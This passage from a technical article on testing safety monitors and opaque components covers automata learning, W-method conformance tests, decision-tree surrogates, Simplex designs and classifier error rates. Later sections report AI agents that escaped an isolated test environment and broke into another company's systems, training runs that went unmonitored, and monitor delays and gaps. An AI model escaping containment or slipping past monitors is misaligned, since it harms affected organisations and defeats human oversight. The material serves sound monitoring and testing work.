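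Some tests must therefore run on the real system. Falsification can be used there because it requires only the ability to run experiments, simulated or physical (*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, 2026). Physical runs are expensive, so the paper's method uses the recorded runs to train a model of how the system moves. Engineers who already have a simulator can repeat a sample of its runs on the real machine, including some that narrowly passed, and compare each pair of trajectories step by step. If the trajectories separate early, the simulated runs in that region are weak evidence, however many cells they fill.

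## Recovering a model of the hidden logic and deriving tests from it

Comparing trajectories shows how a component behaved in particular runs, but not what rules it follows. An auditor without a schematic can try to work out the rules by sending the component inputs, recording its outputs and building a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model that imitates the component. If the surrogate has a finite number of states and transitions, the auditor can match each state and transition to a test, as with the contacts in a relay circuit. The main difficulty is checking that the surrogate imitates the component correctly.

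### Learning a small monitor by experiment

Suppose a monitor receives pressure readings, each high (H) or low (L), and outputs "run" or "stop" after each one. It should stop the plant after two high readings in a row and keep it stopped until somebody restarts the monitor.

| State | Answer to H, and next state | Answer to L, and next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | run, warning | run, normal |
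| Warning | stop, tripped | run, normal |
| Tripped | stop, tripped | stop, tripped |

The auditor cannot see the states, but active automata learning can recover the table from the answers alone. Most of its methods descend from L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* rests on a theorem, summarised in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), that two histories lead to the same state if every possible continuation gets the same answers after both.

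The learning program asks two kinds of question. In an output query, it restarts the component, sends a sequence of inputs and records the answers. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current hypothesis is right and, if not, for a counterexample, a sequence on which the hypothesis and the component differ. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, set out the steps of L#, a recent successor to L*. On the monitor it could proceed like this:

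1. The program sends H and, after a restart, L. Both get "run", so its first hypothesis has one state, which always answers "run".
2. HH turns out to be a counterexample, because the second H gets "stop". The monitor must be in a new state after the first H.
3. The program tries both inputs from the new state. After HH, another H gets "stop" again, so the program assumes that the monitor is still in the new state. The second hypothesis therefore has two states, and in it a low reading after a trip lets the plant run.
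4. HHL is a counterexample, because the monitor answers "stop" to the final L. HH must lead to a third state.
5. The program tries both inputs from the third state, and its next hypothesis matches the table.

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a component with n states can produce at most n − 1 counterexamples. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a method by Rivest and Schapire for finding the informative part of a counterexample. The program replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the known route to the state where that beginning supposedly leads, and checks whether the answer changes. Each check halves the remaining search, so a counterexample of 1,000 inputs needs only about ten queries.

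### Deriving tests with the W-method

A closed component can't tell the program whether a hypothesis is right, so engineers replace the equivalence query with a set of tests derived from the hypothesis. This is called conformance testing. The classic procedure is the W-method, which Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) discovered independently. Each test has three parts:

1. An access sequence takes the component to one of the model's states. For the monitor these are the empty sequence, H and HH.
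2. Up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs follow. One input is enough to try every transition, and the other k look for states that the model lacks.
3. A distinguishing sequence checks that the component has reached the expected state.

If P is the set of access sequences, I the set of inputs and W the set of distinguishing sequences, the tests are all the combinations in

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W.

Telling the monitor's three states apart requires two distinguishing sequences, H and L. The monitor responds to H with "run" in the normal state and "stop" in the other two. It responds to L with "stop" only in the tripped state.

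For k = 0, the first two parts give seven different sequences: the empty one, H, L, HH, HL, HHH and HHL. Adding H or L to each makes 14 tests. Allowing one more input in the middle multiplies the number of tests by at most 1 + 2 = 3, and allowing two more multiplies it by at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Some of the sequences are identical, and others are the beginning of a longer one, so the auditor can run fewer tests.

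| Extra steps (k) | Upper limit | Different sequences | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 1 × 2 = 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 | 30 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 | 62 | 32 |

The eight runs for k = 0 are LH, LL, HLH, HLL, HHHH, HHHL, HHLH and HHLL.

The choice of k matters even for a monitor this small. For the two-state hypothesis in step 3, the tests with k = 0 are H, HH, LH, HHH and HLH. The monitor's outputs match the hypothesis on all five, so an auditor who stopped there would have wrongly accepted a model in which a low reading clears a trip. The tests with k = 1 include HHLH, for which the monitor's output differs from the prediction.

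The auditor can also use the recovered model to check existing tests. Suppose the supplier's test record consists of the runs LLHL and HH. These runs use four of the six transitions in the table, but neither continues after a trip, so the supplier has no evidence that the monitor stays tripped. If the recovered rules combine several conditions, the auditor can measure MC/DC on them too.

### What the guarantee assumes

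If a component passes all the W-method's tests, it provably gives the same outputs as the model for every input sequence, however long. The proof assumes that the component is deterministic, returns to the same initial state at every restart and has at most k more states than the model, and that the model has no redundant states. No coverage percentage in the earlier sections implies anything this strong. But the guarantee only covers agreement with the model. If the monitor trips one reading too late, an accurate model will too, so the auditor needs a requirement to recognise the fault.

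An auditor can detect non-determinism by running the same input sequence repeatedly and looking for different outputs, but can't prove determinism this way, since a rare timing effect may not have occurred yet. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic automata, where the same input can lead to several states, and to weighted automata, whose transitions have numerical weights.

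Restarting the monitor may not erase all of its stored state either. It might keep a count of past trips in permanent memory and behave differently after the hundredth. Repeating some early tests in a different order at the end of the campaign could reveal this.

The method also needs a short list of inputs, but a real monitor receives a pressure such as 87.3 bar. Engineers therefore write an adapter that converts a listed input such as "high" into an actual pressure. If the adapter always sends 95 bar for "high", the tests don't show how the monitor responds to 91 bar, and its threshold might lie between the two. Choosing the boundaries of cells in an ODD poses the same problem.

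### The limit on hidden states

An auditor can't confirm by testing that a closed component has at most k extra states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a component could match the model for as many inputs as the longest test contains, then behave differently. They add that assuming a small k is usually unrealistic, because each additional true-or-false variable in the software can double the number of states. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) accordingly describes a model learned through conformance testing as equivalent to the component only for the input sequences that the program sent.

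Suppose the supplier added a timer that clears the monitor's trip at the fifth low reading in a row. The monitor now has seven states instead of three, because it counts the low readings. It passes all 32 runs for k = 2, since none of them has more than four inputs after the trip. The 64 runs for k = 3 would expose the timer. But if the timer cleared the trip at the sixtieth low reading, the auditor would need k = 58 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ runs. An auditor who suspected a timer could find it with a single run of two high readings followed by 60 low ones.

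Vaandrager and Melse make the assumption less restrictive without adding tests. They prove that the W-method's guarantee also holds for any component whose states can all be reached by an access sequence followed by at most k inputs. For the three-state monitor, the largest component covered grows from four states to seven for k = 1, and from five to 15 for k = 2. For a model of a FreeBSD internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the tests for k = 2 cover components with up to 9,309 states, compared with 57 under the old assumption.

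The new assumption is more plausible, because a programmer's mistake often creates extra states close to the intended ones. But the auditor still can't prove it, and it excludes the monitor with the five-reading timer, whose last hidden state is four steps beyond the trip. Vaandrager and Melse also show that three newer methods, which generate smaller test sets, don't always provide the wider guarantee, so an auditor should ask which method generated the tests.

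Some evidence suggests the tests remain useful when the assumption fails. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues on a train's ceiling speed monitor and an airbag controller with artificial faults. Tests from the W-method and a closely related method detected significantly more faults than random tests, even among faults outside the assumed limit.

Knowing something about the component can make it practical to use larger values of k. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, restrict the middle part of each test to inputs that are likely to matter. For one hypothesis about a coffee machine, leaving two drink buttons out of the middle part reduced the number of tests from 112 to 12. The smaller set is complete only if the ignored inputs are irrelevant, so the method mixes several restricted sets and favours those that have already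 found counterexamples. For the monitor, restricting the middle part to low readings would make it possible to look for long timers with few tests.

In their 2026 paper, Kruger and colleagues save tests in another way. If a component always keeps reporting errors after its first one, a test can stop there. Using this and other knowledge about errors made learning ten to several hundred or more times more efficient, depending on how much the engineers knew. Treating "stop" as such an error would reduce the monitor's eight runs to five. However, this assumes that the monitor stays tripped, which is the property a safety auditor most needs to test. All five runs would end at or before the trip, so a monitor that cleared its trip at the next low reading would pass.

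### Finding faults with an incomplete model

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 50 states and 200 inputs has 10,000 transitions. For k = 2, the W-method needs about 400 million (50 × 200³) sequences, multiplied by the number of distinguishing sequences.

An auditor may not need the whole model, though. In black-box checking, a program checks every intermediate hypothesis against a safety requirement. If the hypothesis breaks the requirement, the program runs the sequence that broke it on the component. If the component breaks the requirement too, the fault is real. Otherwise, the component behaves differently from the hypothesis, and the sequence becomes a counterexample for learning.

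Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested black-box checking on 77 benchmark models, mostly of network protocols and industrial controllers. Where full learning was possible, checking every hypothesis found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the full model first. Where it wasn't, the method still found 94% of the safety violations in a demanding set of 30 industrial benchmarks. One of those systems had 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 requirements.

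On a subset of the benchmarks, black-box checking found every known violation in every repetition. Ordinary model-based testing, which derived tests only from the requirements, found violations of about 70% of the properties, even though it could use ten times as many tests. However, Pellen and colleagues simulated the components from existing finite, deterministic models. A real component that can't be described by such a model might be much harder to learn.

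A violation found in this way is convincing even if the model is crude, because the component itself has reproduced it. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because a 29-state model that satisfies a requirement gives little information about the other 3,937 states.

### Extracting a decision tree from a controller

An engineer can often use a decision tree to approximate a steering or flight controller whose continuous inputs rule out a short table of states. Each branching point in the tree checks a condition, such as whether the obstacle is closer than 20 metres, and each path ends at a leaf that names an action. The engineer runs the controller many times, records each situation with the controller's action, and trains the tree to predict the action. The leaves then form a finite list for the tests to cover.

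Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. For each drone in a team of five, they trained a tree on 100,000 recorded decisions. They measured fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree and the network chose the same action, on another 20,000:

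fidelity = (situations with the same action) ÷ (all situations compared).

Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2% fidelity. When Farooq and Iqbal added features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, fidelity rose to 97.9%. An engineer therefore has to guess which quantities the network responds to, and a poor guess can produce a tree with low fidelity.

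The trees also had about 1,800 questions each, too many to review easily, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts, of 8 to 15 questions each, that lead to possible collisions. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead simplify a tree one edit at a time, keeping an edit only if a statistical test indicates that task performance has not become meaningfully worse. For a safety audit, the test would also need to cover emergencies separately, because removing a rarely used emergency branch might hardly change average performance.

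A tree that uses only the current situation can't imitate a controller whose actions also depend on earlier situations. From such a controller, engineers can extract a finite-state controller, which has internal states like those of the monitor. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two extraction methods. One produced larger controllers, which took up to six times as long to verify.

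### Why 99% agreement may not be enough

Suppose an emergency-braking controller brakes hard in 80 of 10,000 recorded situations. A surrogate that never brakes hard could agree with it in the other 9,920, for a fidelity of 99.2%. The surrogate would have no branch for hard braking, so tests could reach 100% branch coverage on it without ever making the controller brake hard.

Engineers should therefore measure fidelity separately for each action and each kind of situation. In this example, fidelity would be 100% for ordinary driving and 0% for hard braking. Engineers also need to collect more samples where emergencies are likely, since 80 would be too few to check several kinds of emergency.

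Looking only at where the disagreements fall can also mislead. In the drone study, 7% of them occurred when another drone was within two cells, and 68% in crowded areas. The tree could still be unreliable at close range, depending on how often drones came that close. If they did so in 2% of the samples, the tree would be wrong in about 7.4% of those samples, compared with 2.1% overall.

In a closed loop, small disagreements accumulate. If a surrogate disagrees with the controller at a random 1% of steps, about 87% of runs with 200 steps contain at least one disagreement, after which the two may encounter different situations. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound for a tree and a network that disagree in a fraction ε of situations over H steps:

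network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + H × ε.

Their trees had a collision probability of 0.3%, so with ε = 0.021 and H = 200 the bound is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420%. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless. The tree would have to agree with the network in more than 99.996% of situations for the bound to guarantee a collision probability below 1%.

They therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the trees' 0.3%. The probability of capturing all the targets differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. Comparing whole runs is a better check than counting matching actions, though it covers only the starting conditions in the simulation. The result could be different if the drones started close together, for example.

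### Mining requirements from recordings

An auditor may want a few rules about a component instead of a complete model. Requirement mining starts with a template such as "after pressure has been high for two seconds, the monitor trips within t seconds". A program then looks for the smallest t that fits every recorded run. If the slowest trip in 500 recordings took 1.8 seconds, the mined rule has t = 1.8.

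The auditor can then use falsification to search for a run that breaks the rule. If the search finds a trip that takes 2.6 seconds, the program raises t and the search starts again. The final value of t is an estimate of the component's slowest response, not a proven maximum, because the search may have missed a slower one.

A mined rule describes what the component did, which may not be what it should do. An engineer still has to compare the 2.6 seconds with the time the plant can tolerate. Some mined rules may also hold only because the recordings are incomplete. For example, a program might find that a vehicle's monitor never raises an alarm below 50 kilometres per hour, because nobody recorded a dangerous situation at low speed. Such a rule is still useful to the auditor, since looking for a case that breaks it reveals a missing test.

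### Learned probabilistic models and comparisons between controllers

When the same action can have different results, engineers can learn a model with probabilities. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler and Muškardin (2023) learned such models for several standard simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. Their method groups similar situations into a limited number of states, then uses recorded runs to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The result is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Skurka, Junges and colleagues base safety monitors on a related kind of model.

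Tappler and Muškardin checked that their models were accurate enough by calculating a strategy from each one and using it in the original task. The strategies solved the tasks, and in the landing task they performed at least as well as neural-network controllers. This is a demanding test of the model as a whole, but a strategy can succeed while avoiding the parts of the model that are wrong, and an auditor may be most interested in those parts.

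The models can also guide differential testing, which compares two controllers under the same conditions. The auditor uses the model to choose states and steer the system into them, then lets each controller take over and counts the failures. For example, if the old version of a controller fails in 12 of 200 runs from some state and the new one fails in 31, the update has probably made it worse there. Across 100 states, about five would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance, so the auditor should repeat the comparison in the states that show one.

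A later version of the work, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), reports that tests guided by coverage of the learned model revealed significant differences in how often pairs of controllers failed. This comparison needs no access to either network. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes another tool for controllers whose internals are inaccessible. It searches for poor decisions as well as crashes, but assumes that the controller and its surroundings are deterministic. A learned probabilistic model can represent random gusts of wind or sensor noise, but only if they occurred often enough in the recordings for the program to estimate their probabilities.

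## What tests of a safety monitor must exercise

An auditor who has recovered a complete model of the small pressure monitor knows how it responds to any sequence of high and low readings. The plant could still be in danger, because the pressure gauge might freeze at a normal value or the "stop" signal might never reach the pump. A monitor protects a system only if every function in a chain works: sensing, judgement, alarm, intervention, safe fallback and return to normal. Tests need to cover each function and the connections between them, since the part nobody had tested at Fermi 2 was a set of connecting conductors.

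### The Simplex arrangement

The chain is easiest to follow in an arrangement called Simplex, originally designed to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller uses simple, well-understood methods and may do little more than stop the system. A safety monitor selects which of the two is in control. *GURU* (2026), which applies the idea to teams of AI agents, lists earlier uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

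The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still rescue the system. Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at v metres per second, and the safe controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, starting 0.5 seconds after the monitor's decision. The car needs

distance to stop = 0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 8) metres.

At 20 metres per second that is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres before the monitor reacts, so the threshold should be at least 37 metres. With a threshold of 30 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second even if every component worked as designed. Tests that check only whether the monitor switches at its threshold would still pass.

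Engineers have several ways to decide when to switch, and each needs its own tests. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes formulas, worked out in advance, for predicting only one control period ahead. Tests of these formulas should include a period that runs late. Other designs check each proposed sequence of commands while the system is running, and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. Tests of these designs should force the check to time out, since that may never happen on a lightly loaded test computer.

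### Behaviours to cover in each part of the chain

| Function | Behaviours the tests should include |
|---|---|
| Sensing | normal, noisy, missing, late and frozen readings; sensors that disagree |
| Judgement | danger just beyond the limit; correct silence just inside it; every inhibited state |
| Alarm | arrival at whoever or whatever must act; the longest delay; a second danger during the first alarm |
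| Intervention | hand-over in the middle of a manoeuvre; commands from the untrusted controller no longer taking effect |
| Safe fallback | rescue from the worst recoverable situation, followed until the system is safe |
| Return to normal | return after recovery; refusal to return while danger remains; repeated switching |

Sensing depends first on where the monitor sits, because it can check only the actions that pass that point, as *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) notes for AI agents. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's training runs were unmonitored when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in July 2026. OpenAI says it has closed this gap.

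Missing and frozen readings need separate tests. If a distance sensor stops sending data, the monitor can easily detect this. But if the sensor keeps sending "40 metres" while the real gap closes at 5 metres per second, the gap falls to 10 metres after six seconds and every reading still looks normal. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component explicitly report when its inputs are unavailable or too uncertain. Testers then need to check that the component makes this report and that the monitor acts on it.

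Even working sensors give a monitor imperfect information. Skurka and colleagues describe an aircraft that watches ground traffic through cameras as it approaches a runway. The monitor estimates the probability that a vehicle will come too close within a certain number of steps, and raises an alarm if this probability exceeds a threshold. The safety requirement concerns the vehicles' true positions, but the monitor has only the positions perceived through the cameras, so testers should record both. If an alarm is missing because the camera images contained no sign of the vehicle, improving how the monitor calculates risk will not help.

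Tests must include situations where the monitor should stay silent, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would pass every test where an alarm is correct. In some of these situations there is a danger, but the monitor has been inhibited. For example, if a driver can inhibit a collision monitor while parking, one test should check that it stays silent 50 centimetres from a wall, and another that it works again once the car drives off. Testers should also try inhibiting it during an alarm, which the designers may not have considered.

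Testers should time the whole chain, because delays add up along it. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor its own AI agents. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 this system raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model in training reaching the internet, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also tested its new monitors by replaying the records of an earlier incident, in which agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and later broken into another company's systems. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That was fast enough for this incident, but 30 minutes would be too slow for a monitor in a car. A replay also tests only the first half of the chain, because recorded agents can't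 respond to an attempt to stop them.

The hand-over can fail even when both controllers are sound. The safe controller may have been idle for hours, and if it starts from old measurements, its first commands may be wrong. Testers should force hand-overs during turns and lane changes as well as on a straight road. They should also let runs continue after the first hand-over. Suppose the learned controller settles 9 metres behind the car ahead, the safe controller settles at 12, and the monitor switches in both directions at 10 metres. Control will then pass back and forth throughout the journey. Requiring a gap of 11.5 metres before the return would make the switching less frequent, but the learned controller would still close the gap each time. A test that ended at the first successful intervention would miss this, and so would tests of each controller alone.

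### Passing a rule without testing it

Suppose the requirement for a monitor is "if distance falls below 10 m, brake within 0.5 s". An engineer runs 1,000 simulations, and a program finds no violations. If the distance never fell below 10 m, the requirement held in every run, but the runs provide no evidence about whether the car would have braked.

Logicians call such a pass vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually be followed by a grant, which holds in a system that never receives a request. The simplest vacuity check counts how often the "if" part of a rule came true. For the 1,000 simulations the count is zero, so the engineer should report the rule as untested.

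*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the check to each clause of a rule. The method first rewrites the rule without "if", as "at every moment, either the distance is at least 10 metres or the car brakes within 0.5 seconds". A program then deletes one of the two clauses and checks whether the run still satisfies the other. If it does, the deleted clause was not needed for the run to satisfy the rule.

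The following three runs all satisfy the full rule. In run 1, the distance stays above 24 metres and the car never brakes. In run 2, the distance stays above 12 metres and the car brakes throughout. In run 3, the car drives normally until the distance falls to 9 metres, then brakes 0.3 seconds after crossing the limit.

| Rule after deleting one clause | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance is always at least 10 m | satisfied | satisfied | broken |
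| The car always brakes within 0.5 s | broken | satisfied | broken |

Only run 3 needed both clauses. It breaks the first shortened rule because the car came too close and had to brake. It breaks the second because at other times the car was far enough away and correctly did not brake. The check therefore covers times when the monitor correctly does nothing as well as times when it intervenes. It works on recorded signals, so engineers can apply it to a simulation, the real hardware or a closed component.

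Clause coverage still leaves many situations untested. Run 3 covers both clauses by crossing the limit once, at one speed and with one delay. The engineer also needs runs in which the distance falls to 9.9 metres, drops below 10 metres for only a tenth of a second, or crosses the limit while the computer is busy.

### Creating the situations a rule is about

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) note in *STADA* that tests which never meet a rule's precondition are of little value for checking the rule. Random simulations may rarely meet it, so *STADA* generates tests from the rule itself. For example, one rule about overtaking a bicycle has the precondition that the car is behind the bicycle at a safe distance and later in front of it. Its postcondition is that the distance stays safe in between.

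Their program works out the ways the precondition can come true. If the precondition contains "A or B", it makes separate cases for A alone, B alone and both together. MC/DC does not require the case with both, as the shutdown rule showed. For each case, the program sets up a starting scene, plans varied routes and runs the simulation. The program controls nothing about the car under test except its route, so it keeps other vehicles close to the car by slowing those ahead and speeding up those behind.

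In experiments with two driving systems, the method covered more than twice as much as the best of three alternatives on the most detailed coverage criterion, and 75% more on the coarsest. It matched the best alternative's coverage using one-sixth as many simulations.

### "Never violated" and "covered" in a banking program

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) separates the two notions in a case study on bank transfers. The rule is that a transfer must not change the total money in all accounts. An AI model wrote a program that simulates transfers between six accounts, and a check compares the total before and after each transfer. The rule would hold even in a run where the bank refused every transfer for lack of funds and no money moved.

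Farchi asked the AI model what to check in order to know that the tests had covered the rule. It proposed five obligations:

1. Compare the totals immediately before and after every transfer.
2. Include both a successful and a refused transfer of each type.
3. Include transfers between different users and different accounts.
4. Follow a scheduled transfer from its entry in the list, through the waiting period, to its execution.
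5. Include at least one step with several transfers.

The fourth obligation shows that a coverage list can grow while the rule stays the same. Adding scheduled transfers lengthened the program from 106 to 265 lines and created new ways to lose money, but the rule was still that the total must remain constant.

Farchi reviewed the list and judged it adequate, and AI-generated code then measured 100% coverage. The distinction is sound, but that figure is weak evidence because AI wrote the program, the list and the code that measured coverage, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. The list also has no obligation to test a transfer from an account to itself, which the specification does not explicitly forbid. Suppose a program reads a balance of 100 twice, writes 100 − 30 for the sender and then writes 100 + 30 for the recipient. If both are the same account, its final balance is 130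 and the bank has created money. The comparison of totals would catch this error only if a test included such a transfer.

Full coverage of one rule also gives no information about other rules. In a later step, the AI model drafted formal descriptions of the program's operations that allowed a user to take money from someone else's account. Farchi noticed this in review. The check on the total could not have detected it, because theft leaves the total unchanged.

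### Learned monitors

Many learned monitors have no "if" clauses for tests to cover, so the list of things to cover has to come from the hazards. For example, a text classifier scores how likely a passage written by or for a language model is to be harmful, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its hazards might be fraud, threats and poisoning, each in several languages and in both direct and indirect wording. A detector of unfamiliar input works the same way, but scores how much each camera image differs from the training data. Its hazards are kinds of unfamiliarity, such as unknown objects, unusual weather and failed cameras.

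The tests for each hazard also need near misses, which are harmless cases that resemble the hazard. A bank's warning to customers may quote a fraudulent message, a character in a crime novel may make threats, and a hospital's guidance on poisoning names the same substances a poisoner would. For the detector, a near miss could be a familiar street with a new advertisement on a wall.

Testers then calculate two rates:

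miss rate = (dangerous cases without an alarm) ÷ (all dangerous cases)

false-alarm rate = (harmless cases with an alarm) ÷ (all harmless cases).

The following invented results for a text classifier show why they should do so for each group and each threshold in use.

| Group | Texts | Alarms at threshold 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 150 | 149 | 147 | 135 |
| Threats | 40 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
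| Poisoning | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless near misses | 100 | 46 | 21 | 7 |
| Ordinary harmless texts | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 11 of the 200 dangerous texts (5.5%), including six of the ten about poisoning. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 still leaves three of those six undetected and more than doubles the false alarms on near misses. The classifier probably needs better training on poisoning, which would not have been clear from the overall miss rate. Ten texts are too few to estimate the miss rate for poisoning with any precision.

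Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when danger is rare. If one text in 10,000 is dangerous, a rate of 0.5% produces about 50 false alarms for each dangerous text, and reviewers may start to dismiss alarms without reading them. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of dangerous cases than real traffic does, so testers can't infer the reviewers' workload directly from the test results.

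A threshold's effect can also change after testing, when an operator adjusts it or an update shifts the scores. The tests should include cases that score just above and just below the threshold, and engineers can alter it to see whether any test result changes.

OpenAI's monitors show how a developer can check a threshold while a monitor is in use. The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list several layers, including simple probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and human responders. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company set the probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. It also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, OpenAI could expect about 60 in all the unflagged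 traffic. This estimate excludes problems the reviewer also misses.

When a monitor has several layers, separate results for each layer can make the whole monitor seem more reliable than it is. If each of three layers forwarded 90% of the dangerous cases it received, only 73% would reach a person. Testers therefore have to follow dangerous cases from the first layer to the last.

### Error rates of a laboratory monitor

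In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in monitors for simulated laboratory robots. A language model converts written safety rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into checks that a program can run. Before the robot carries out an action, the monitor allows, modifies or blocks it. The researchers tested each version on rules from sources left out of its training.

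| How the monitors were produced | Unsafe events | False interventions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text patterns | 34.2% | 8.3% | 72.4% |
| Language model without special training | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% |
| Full LabGuard system | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

The full system reduced both kinds of error, so a lower threshold alone does not explain the gain. But 23.8% is a high rate of unsafe events for a safety monitor. The comparison with 39.5% also makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with simple pattern matching would, since pattern matching did better than the untrained language model. Many of the errors probably arose before the monitor started running, when the full system extracted conditions from written rules. Those conditions exactly matched the human annotators' versions in only 23.1% of cases, although a differently worded condition may sometimes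 work as well.

Unlike a miss rate, the unsafe-event rate also depends on how often the robot attempts something dangerous, so a more careful robot would lower it without any change to the monitor. To test the monitors more directly, Yang and colleagues built 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios in seven hazard categories. The safe scenarios test whether a monitor raises no alarm when none is needed, but with only 30 of them, one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by more than three percentage points. The unsafe scenarios average only ten per category.

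In another experiment, the monitors intervened less than 0.5% of the time and the robot completed its tasks as well as before. This is a good result if the runs contained few dangers. A monitor that never intervened would score even better on these measures, so testers need to know how many interventions were needed.

### When the monitor and the controller fail together

The Simplex architecture tolerates a bad decision by the learned controller as long as the monitor detects it. Testing the controller and monitor separately can't show how often both will fail in the same situation.

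Suppose engineers test a learned controller and its monitor in the same 10,000 situations with an obstacle ahead. The controller fails to brake in 100 of them, and the monitor fails to raise an alarm in 100. If the failures were unrelated, the monitor would miss 1% of the controller's 100 failures, which leaves one situation in 10,000 without protection. But both components use the same camera, and in 200 of the situations low sun shines into it, so their failures may coincide more often.

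| Situations | Number | Controller fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 200 | 80 | 80 | 32 |
| Other light | 9,800 | 20 | 20 | 0.04 on average |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | about 32 |

In low sun each component fails 40% of the time, so even if nothing else links their failures, both fail in 16% of those 200 situations. The car is then unprotected 32 times as often as you would expect from the separate results. If the two components also used the same network to detect obstacles, they might fail in the same 100 situations. The separate totals of 100 are consistent with any number of joint failures from 0 to 100.

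Engineers have long known this problem from duplicated equipment. *GURU* reports that experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to software faults common to every identical copy as the main cause of simultaneous failures, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues that running several copies of a learned component gives little protection against faults they share, whereas using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces shared failures.

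In the example, the engineers could give the monitor a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not depend on daylight. If its 100 failures were then spread evenly over all conditions, the expected number of joint failures would fall from 32 to one. The engineers would still have to test the pair in fog, which can impair both a camera and a lidar. Different sensors also give no protection if both designs use the same wrong requirement, such as the 30-metre threshold.

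Testers can find joint failures by running the controller and the monitor on the same recorded situations and counting, for each condition, the cases in which both are wrong. They also need closed-loop runs, and they should repeat both kinds of test after any update to the controller, even if the monitor has not changed. A new version of the controller might brake correctly in low sun but fail in tunnels, and the old results would not show whether the monitor works there.

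## Planting faults to see whether the tests notice

Repeating the tests after an update only helps if they would fail when the update introduces a fault. Engineers can check this by planting faults themselves, a technique called mutation testing. They make a copy of the system with one small fault in it, called a mutant, rerun the tests and see whether any of them fails. After many mutants, they calculate

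mutation score = (mutants that at least one test detects) ÷ (mutants that really behave differently from the original).

Suppose a monitor should trip when the pressure rises above 100 bar. One mutant trips at 100 bar or more, and another trips only above 110 bar.

| Pressure in the test | Correct monitor | Mutant: 100 or more | Mutant: above 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no trip | no trip | no trip |
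| 150 | trip | trip | trip |
| 105 | trip | trip | no trip |
| 100 | no trip | trip | no trip |

Tests at 50 and 150 produce both outcomes, so decision coverage is 100%, but they detect neither mutant. A further test at 105 detects the mutant with the higher limit and raises the score to 50%, and one at 100 detects the other. *MIST-RL* (2026) trains an AI model to write tests by rewarding it for each new mutant the tests detect, and its standard mutations include this kind of boundary change.

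### Reaching a fault and seeing its effect

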